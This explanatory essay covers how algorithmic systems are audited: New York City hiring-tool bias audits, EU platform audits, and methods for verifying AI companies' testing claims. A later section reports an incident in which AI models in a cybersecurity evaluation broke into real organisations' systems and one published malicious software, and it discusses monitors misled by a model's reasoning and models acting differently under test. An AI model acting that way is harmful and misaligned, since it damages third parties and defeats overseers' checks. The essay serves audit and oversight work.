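The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that is able. Calibration makes the group's total score equal to its number of able members, so

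p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

If *p* differs between the groups, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, meaning the tool never makes a mistake.

Two auditors could therefore both describe the tool in the table accurately and still seem to contradict each other. One would report that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and the other that its errors favour group A.

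Auditors who leave the choice of standard to others still take a side if they agree to calculate only the figure that flatters the client. A better report would name the standard, identify who chose it, and include the measures on which the tool does badly. The row "able to do the job" may also depend on a judgement. If it comes from managers who underrated group B's past work, the true number is higher than 30, and several of the percentages below it are wrong too. An auditor can confirm that the managers' ratings were copied correctly, but this doesn't show that the ratings were fair.

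### What New York City's law requires

The yearly bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 examines only whom the tool selects, without considering who could do the job. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the audit's minimum content. The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.

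The tool in the table selects 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Group B's impact ratio is therefore 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Under the "four-fifths rule", US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, describes this as a rule of thumb.

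A low ratio could also be due to chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its expected random variation:

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.9

The 0.40 is the selection rate for both groups together. A z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation here. With only ten applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be about 0.9, and the ratio of 0.60 would be weak evidence of bias. The city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

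It has set no pass mark either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit certifies only the measurement, and any standard has to come from those other laws. A pass mark of 0.80 would also create a conflict in this example. To meet it, the tool would have to recommend 40 people from group B, of whom at most 30 are able. Its recommendations would then be right at most 75 percent of the time for group B and 80 percent for group A.

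Auditors are not independent under the law if they work for the employer or the vendor, have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool and coordinate data collection, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

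### Few audits, and many gaps in them

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 trained students searched for material from 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that hire Cornell University graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

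The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two companies could use the same software, but only one would need an audit if the other gave more weight to a recruiter's opinion. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

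Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but the published results may not be typical. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that withholding an audit could be rational, because fines reach at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

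In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.8.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those applicants out. The team calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose 50 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their group. If all 50 were in group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 30/150, or 20 percent, and its impact ratio would be 0.40. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 80/150, or 53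 percent, and the ratio would be 1.07.

On this assumption, the true value of 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The team accepts that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28 percent, which is still enough to make a passing result doubtful. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

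### What the state's review of enforcement found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined audits published by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. These cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods used, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

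DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent did not reach DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. The 32 companies whose audits were reviewed had all published something, so the review also does not show how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

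DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential cases the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

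The duty to audit appears unchanged in 2026, though enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but adds no requirements to the bias audit. At the federal level, a 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny, which could make it less risky for employers to publish a low ratio.

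### How an unfair tool can pass

An employer or vendor can influence the result of a bias audit without falsifying any numbers. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models because they give better figures. New York's rules leave many opportunities to do this. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur note.

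An employer can limit the data in an audit to certain regions or periods if the published summary explains this. It can also rely on results pooled from several employers and different kinds of job, and pooling can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 in each job, but the pooled figures are 90 of 200 for both sexes, a ratio of 1.0.

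*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. The researchers obtained data on 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. Across all positions, the company's tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined positions separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6 percent of positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

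In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company did constrain them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one is about how the company built some of its models and the later one is about what happened to real applicants. In the later study, most applicants had not stated their race, and the team expects its figures to understate the problem.

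If an employer has too little data of its own, the audit can use artificial test data. About 16 percent of the audit reports Gerchick and colleagues collected used such data. In some, the auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, so these audits had little chance of finding bias.

An audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law does not require results by age or disability. In 2023 an employer settled a case with the EEOC over software that automatically rejected older applicants, although the same software could have produced perfect ratios for sex and race.

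For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of B's rate to A's is then 1.0. If 18 of the 20 highest scorers are in group A and two are in group B, and the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.11.

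The audited version of a tool may differ from the one in use. An employer can rely on an audit for a year, and the city's guidance does not mention updates during that year. A vendor could also show the auditor a more carefully balanced version than the one it sells. Records of real applications offer some protection because they show what the tool did in use, while test data show only what the supplied version does.

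Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to a public register, keep old audits available, state the tool's version number and cover more groups. A register would have spared the researchers hundreds of hours of searching, and would make it harder for a company to replace an unfavourable report unnoticed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, which may contradict the city's current guidance on pooling.

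*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking whether each decision would have changed if certain details of the applicant had been different. This could expose unfair treatment that averages hide. However, the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as bias, and a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another. None of these remedies would make an employer publish an audit it prefers to withhold, so an enforcement agency would have to check the register for missing entries.

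### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy hiring software from one vendor, the tool can repeatedly reject the same people even if it treats every group alike. This ethical concern is separate from group bias, and an impact ratio cannot detect it. The ratio is based on how many people in each group the tool selects, so it does not show whether the tool keeps rejecting the same individuals.

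Bommasani and colleagues followed applicants across employers to test whether the same people were rejected everywhere. Among people who applied for four positions, the pymetrics tools rejected 10 percent all four times. The tools rejected about 42 percent of applications on average, so four unrelated decisions at that rate would reject only about 3 percent of people every time. The team made a more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, and found that people were rejected from every position more often than chance would predict, however many applications they made.

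For contrast, they reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the types of job, so the comparison does not prove that sharing a vendor caused the difference. But an obvious mechanism is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against that person at several companies.

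To test whether these applicants were simply unsuited to the work, the team had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. By the tools' own measure, then, nobody was unsuited to every job, though many of the jobs they were recommended for may have been in the wrong city or profession. In a more realistic simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

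An auditor could reliably measure the rate of repeated rejection, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether it is acceptable. There is no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and an employer could reasonably argue that it owes applicants a fair assessment, not one that differs from its competitors'.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring auditors to judge compliance. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit of all their duties under the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three permitted verdicts as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the verdict is not fully positive,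 the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, whereas New York's law requires neither a verdict nor a remedy.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Strengthening DSA Compliance Through Social Media Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which analyses four of the reports. The published versions omit confidential material.

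Some of the duties are precise enough to test directly. Article 38 requires platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can check that the option exists, then give two test accounts very different viewing histories, switch the option on for both and see whether their feeds still differ.

Other duties are much vaguer. Platforms that children can use must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children's privacy, safety and security. An auditor could set up accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and count how many of the first 1,000 recommended videos promote self-harm. Another auditor could verify a count of four, but the Act has no threshold for deciding whether four is too many. To reach a verdict, someone has to set one or ask an easier question, such as whether the platform assessed the risk and followed its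 own plan. The easier question can be answered with firmer evidence, but a platform with a weak plan could pass. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness, because they relied on Facebook's own description of its privacy programme.

Sampling adds to the uncertainty, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines its role in these audits. By the rule of thumb for clean queries, a random sample of 300 content removals with no mistakes is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1 percent, which would mean up to 100,000 wrongful removals on a platform that removes ten million posts. Those removals might all affect speakers of one small language, and the sample might include none of their posts. An auditor who suspects this should sample that language separately and report its error rate alongside the overall verdict.

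## How an auditor verifies that testing was done as reported

The translation company's second claim was that, before release, its security team spent six weeks trying to extract customers' text and failed. Suppose the company also reports that the team made 2,000 attempts. An auditor who arrives a year later has missed the tests, but can still examine the logs, question the staff and experiment on the model. A dishonest company can defeat some of these methods much more easily than others.

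### Six methods, from weakest to strongest

Reading the report takes less work than any other method. The auditor can see whether it gives dates, model versions and numbers of attempts, and whether the arithmetic works. For example, a success rate of 3.7 percent cannot come from 50 attempts, because one success is 2 percent and two are 4 percent. But someone who invents results carefully can keep them consistent, so reading mainly catches mistakes and careless fabrication.

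The auditor can also trace a figure in the report back to the raw logs and recount it. Tracing from the logs to the report is just as useful because it can reveal a successful attack that the company left out. But tracing does not detect good forgeries or logs that the company never handed over. It can also fail to show that the team attacked a different model from the one named in the log.

Staff know things that aren't logged, so the auditor can interview engineers separately and ask for details missing from the report, such as which attack came closest to working and who decided to stop testing. However, staff can rehearse a false story, and people who sincerely believe something untrue will confirm it confidently.

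An auditor can watch the team run a test to learn what the procedure involves in practice. If each attempt takes one person an hour, a report that four people made 2,000 attempts in six weeks is implausible, because they would have only 960 hours in that time if they worked 40-hour weeks. This method misses anything that staff do only when nobody is watching, and a well-run test today is weak evidence that last year's was run well.

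To repeat a sample, the auditor chooses some logged attempts and reruns them on a stored copy of the model. Most language models' output is partly random, so the auditor should run each attempt several times and compare how often it succeeds with the logged results. A large difference suggests that the logs are false or came from a different model. Rerunning attempts does not reveal that a company has since trained its model to resist the logged attacks, or that the original attacks were too weak.

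Tests that the company has not seen provide the strongest evidence about the system, because the company cannot prepare for them. They are poor evidence of whether the company did the testing it reported. If the auditor's attacks succeed, the company's team may still have tested honestly but lacked the skill to find the same flaws. Unseen tests can also miss problems if the system detects test conditions and changes its behavior, as Volkswagen's cars did.

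### How many records to check

Checking 2,000 logs by hand would take too long, so the auditor draws some at random. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance that one random record is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that *k* of them are all genuine is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of the records are false and the auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If only 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the auditor needs to check about 300 records to bring it back to 95 percent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 60 works about as well for two million logs as for 2,000.

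The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, the chance in the first example falls from 95 to 78 percent. The auditor also has to draw the sample, because a company that chooses it or learns of it in advance can make sure the sampled records are in order.

Random sampling is good at detecting widespread fabrication but can easily miss a single important lie. Suppose the company rewrote only one of 2,000 logs, from the day an attack succeeded. A random sample of 60 logs would have a 3 percent chance of including it. So the auditor should also pick some records deliberately, such as those from the last days before release.

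A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only the records the auditor can draw from. Suppose the team made 2,050 attempts, 50 succeeded, and the company handed over only the 2,000 that failed. Every record handed over is genuine, so *f* is zero, and even a check of all 2,000 would find nothing wrong.

To look for withheld records, the auditor needs information collected for another purpose. If the logs account for 900 hours of processor time and the company paid for 1,100, the auditor can ask what happened in the other 200. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's public and private documents and paying rewards to whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the problem is hard, because someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act may leave little trace.

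### Assurance cases

After the auditor has checked the records, somebody has to explain why the records support the conclusion. An assurance case sets this out as a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a version called a safety case.

Suppose the translation company claims that no customer can get the model to reveal another customer's contract. It argues that this follows from four smaller claims, which the auditor checks one at a time:

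| Smaller claim | Company's evidence | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The team tried the strongest known attacks | A dated list of methods | The list matches the published research of the time |
| Every attempt failed | 2,000 logs | 60 random logs match the report |
| The team attacked the model now in service | The model version in each log | The company updated the model three months later |
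| The team would have noticed a leak | A program that compares each output with the contracts | The program detects only exact copies |

The last finding is the most serious. The auditor feeds the program a contract with one word changed in each sentence, and the program reports no leak. Some of the 2,000 attacks recorded as failures may therefore have succeeded, even though every log is genuine. The company could run a better program over the saved outputs, then repeat the attacks on the updated model.

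Companies usually write their own assurance cases and may leave out the claims they cannot support. In this example, nothing in the table covers an output filter that the company could switch off. The auditor should look for missing claims as well as test those listed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with more time and access can verify more of such a case. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by what the auditor must still take on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

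| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
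| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

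The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is especially important for claims about testing. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model but cannot tell whether the company's practice matches its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that customers get the audited model. These checks can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

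They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because the auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing. A company can also change its systems at any moment, so a conclusion may be out of date within days unless automated monitoring detects the change.

Secrecy is the remaining obstacle, as it is in arms control. Secure enclaves, like the protected areas WhatsApp uses, could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the company the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models not in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's recent work at Anthropic fell well short of AAL-3 because METR had no authority to insist on a check.

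### Fixing the model and the test in advance

Technical methods can replace some of this trust. Suppose a company reports that its model leaked text in response to two of 10,000 test questions. An auditor would want proof that the company ran this test on this model and that customers now get the same model.

A company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of a file, so that an auditor can detect any later change to the file. To commit to a model, the company runs its weights through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the file's contents are easy to guess, such as "pass" or "fail", the company adds a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise anyone could fingerprint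 both possibilities and see which one matches.

In an audit, both sides can use commitments:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model and its settings.
2. The auditor publishes a fingerprint of the test questions, without revealing them.
3. The company runs the test and publishes a fingerprint of all 10,000 transcripts.
4. Only then does the auditor announce which transcripts to check.

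Neither side can now alter its files unnoticed. If the company also commits to a list of planned tests, the auditor can see when a result is missing. This takes little effort and partly protects against withheld records. But a company could commit to 20 models and later reveal only the one that did best, so the auditor should count the commitments. The fingerprints also don't prove that the committed model wrote the transcripts.

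An auditor can check that a test was done as reported if it runs under remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it ran. Apple and WhatsApp use this method for their private AI servers. The statement can cover the model, the questions, the scoring program and the result. Public logs can keep these statements, as Miller explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), so outsiders can check later what ran on a given day. This method takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, but the auditor has to trust the hardware, and researchers have extracted signing keys from it.

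### What zero-knowledge proofs can do, and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular output came from running a committed model on a particular prompt, without revealing the model's weights or relying on special hardware. The method depends on random checks that take far less work than repeating the computation. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To check a claimed product C of two *n* × *n* matrices A and B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

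A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the full product by the usual method. When *n* is 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as *r* comes from a large enough range and the prover fixed C before learning *r*. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind for every step of the model, and the verifier can check each step without seeing the matrices.

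Producing such a proof has typically taken at least a thousand times as much computing as the original task. Recent systems need far less. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic introduced FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month. The table combines figures from *Sable* and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

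| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Computing, compared with an ordinary run | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
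| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable, because each team measured against a different serving system. FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment can cover some 16 million requests. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely, so Sable suits audits of models whose weights are already public.

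The systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as valid, so a company could cut a damaging last sentence from a test transcript and still prove the rest. A Sable proof covers every token in the reply and where the reply ends. Solberg is Sable's developer and so has an interest in the comparison, but credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, a much larger model and a protocol with computer-checked security proofs.

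Those security proofs apply to the protocol on paper. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol and a running program, and that its developers do not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Backpropagation Clipping had a similar problem, because its privacy proof was no help once the code contained a mistake.

Another difficulty is that both systems prove results about a modified model. Ordinary inference rounds numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on different runs. Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic so that there is one exact result to prove. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the highest probability to the same next token as the original in only 86 percent of positions, and FlashProve's converted model does so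 in 91 or 93 percent, depending on the text. Unless customers also get the converted model, a company could prove its test results for that model and sell them a different one.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by allowing small rounding differences at each step. Providers can keep their usual software, and a verifier can check an 8 MB proof in about a hundredth of a second. In trials with five models, the method never rejected an honest computation. An auditor would want to know how much a dishonest provider could change without exceeding the allowed differences.

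Proofs become practical for an audit when combined with commitments and sampling. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Proving 10,000 transcripts of that length would cost about $640, but it would occupy one graphics processor for nearly 11 days and produce 1.4 terabytes of proofs. If the company first commits to all the transcripts, the auditor can request proofs for just 60 chosen at random. These would cost about $4, take an hour and a half, and have a 95 percent chance of exposing a company that had taken 5 percent of its transcripts from another model.

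### Comparing two models' answers

A provider can save money by replacing an expensive model with a weaker one, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out. Auditors can check for such a switch without a full proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider supply a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. An auditor who has a copy of the model then reruns the prompt and compares the fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences.

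An auditor who can only send queries has to compare the answers statistically. Suppose the auditor asks the audited model and the public service to name a colour, 1,000 times each. The first answers "blue" 40 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The test used earlier for hiring rates gives

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.7

This is far above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two are almost certainly not the same model with the same settings. Small differences are much harder to detect. If the true rates were 35 and 34 percent, the auditor would need about 17,500 answers from each model to have a 50 percent chance of a significant result. An auditor who tries many prompts also needs a stricter threshold, because the results for some prompts will differ by chance.

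A comparison that finds no difference cannot prove that two models are identical. The provider might use the weaker model only for rare requests, or recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. Brundage and colleagues add that researchers have barely studied whether such tests can detect a change in a model's standing instructions or in the filters around it. Removing a filter could matter more for safety than changing the weights.

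### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen defeated most of these methods without forging any test results. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in about 482,000 of the company's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test. It used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

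An auditor would have found accurate figures in the laboratory reports and logs that matched them. An auditor who watched or repeated a test would have seen the car pass again. Random sampling would have found no false records because there were none. The tested cars ran the same software as the cars on sale, so even a cryptographic proof of that match would have been correct.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In a 2014 report, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. For about a year the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, so interviews would have misled an auditor too. Regulators kept testing until Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

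An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Auditors can look for this in records of ordinary use, the equivalent of a road test, but they cannot find a hidden rule by reading the model's weights the way an engineer might find one in a car's software.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Unlike Volkswagen, which knew that its cars were cheating, the people responsible for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests sincerely believed that the tests had no internet access when they did. The security company Irregular had built exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a piece of hidden text. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and neither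 company knew. Three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 computers downloaded and ran.

The false claim about these tests was that the network was sealed. A report could have quoted the instructions accurately and still repeated the error, and people interviewed would have repeated it in good faith. Commitments to the model and the instructions would also have matched, because both were exactly as stated. An assurance case would have needed evidence that the network was sealed, which the instructions did not provide. An auditor could have tested this within minutes by trying to open a public website from inside the exercise. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

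Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system. The logs recorded these break-ins, but random sampling would probably have missed them. A random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. For events this rare, searching the logs for real internet addresses is far more efficient.

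The review was also incomplete. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found the transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

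A model used to read another model's logs can be misled by them. Anthropic tested monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. An outside check is therefore valuable. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

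Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it wrote that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It based this largely on what the models had written as they worked, and in September it called that a mistake. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Auditors should treat a model's account of its own conduct like an engineer's answer in an interview, as a lead to check against other evidence.

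Nobody could responsibly repeat the original test, because that would mean attacking real companies again, so Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using these results to predict what the models would do on the real internet.

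## Records of where training data came from

Suppose the translation company trains two models on the same novel, one using a file it bought and the other using a file from a pirate site with exactly the same text. If everything else about the training is identical, the two models can end up with the same weights. No test of the models could then show which one was trained on the pirated file, so an auditor has to look for a receipt or a download log.

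In practice, pirated and paid-for copies differ a little. A pirated scan may contain misprints or an advertisement for the pirate site, and a model might repeat them. But developers usually remove such oddities, and a misprint can at most point to a particular file. It doesn't show whether anyone paid for that file.

Something similar happened at Anthropic, which three authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the company had three pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, and had also bought and scanned the book in print. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and the court held that this covered training on the books and scanning the printed ones, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. The court reasoned that excusing a company that steals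 books it could have bought would "destroy" the market for them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

### Four claims about data

A developer can make four different claims about its training data. From easiest to hardest to verify, they are:

1. "We trained on this novel."
2. "We had the right to use this novel."
3. "We did not train on that pirate library."
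4. "This list of our sources is complete."

One good record, such as a training log that names the file and gives a fingerprint matching the text, can confirm that a company trained a model on a particular novel. Developers seldom have a reason to claim falsely that they used a work, though one might exaggerate how much prestigious licensed material it used.

The right to use the novel depends on a licence granted by whoever owned the rights. A publisher may have the right to print a book but not to license it for AI training, and the contract that would settle the matter may be among the author's private papers. A developer without a licence may rely on fair use, which only a court can decide. In the New York Times case against OpenAI, news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and the judge had still not ruled on fair use in early November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI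 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Until courts settle such questions, an auditor can report how the developer obtained a work and which legal argument it relies on, but cannot certify that the use was lawful.

To confirm that a company did not use a pirate library, the auditor has to search everything the company used, including data it has since deleted. Searching for the library's name misses a renamed copy, and searching for exact sentences misses rewritten text.

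Verifying that a list of sources is complete is even harder, because the auditor doesn't know what to search for. A complete list would settle the claim about the pirate library, but finding no trace of that library wouldn't rule out others.

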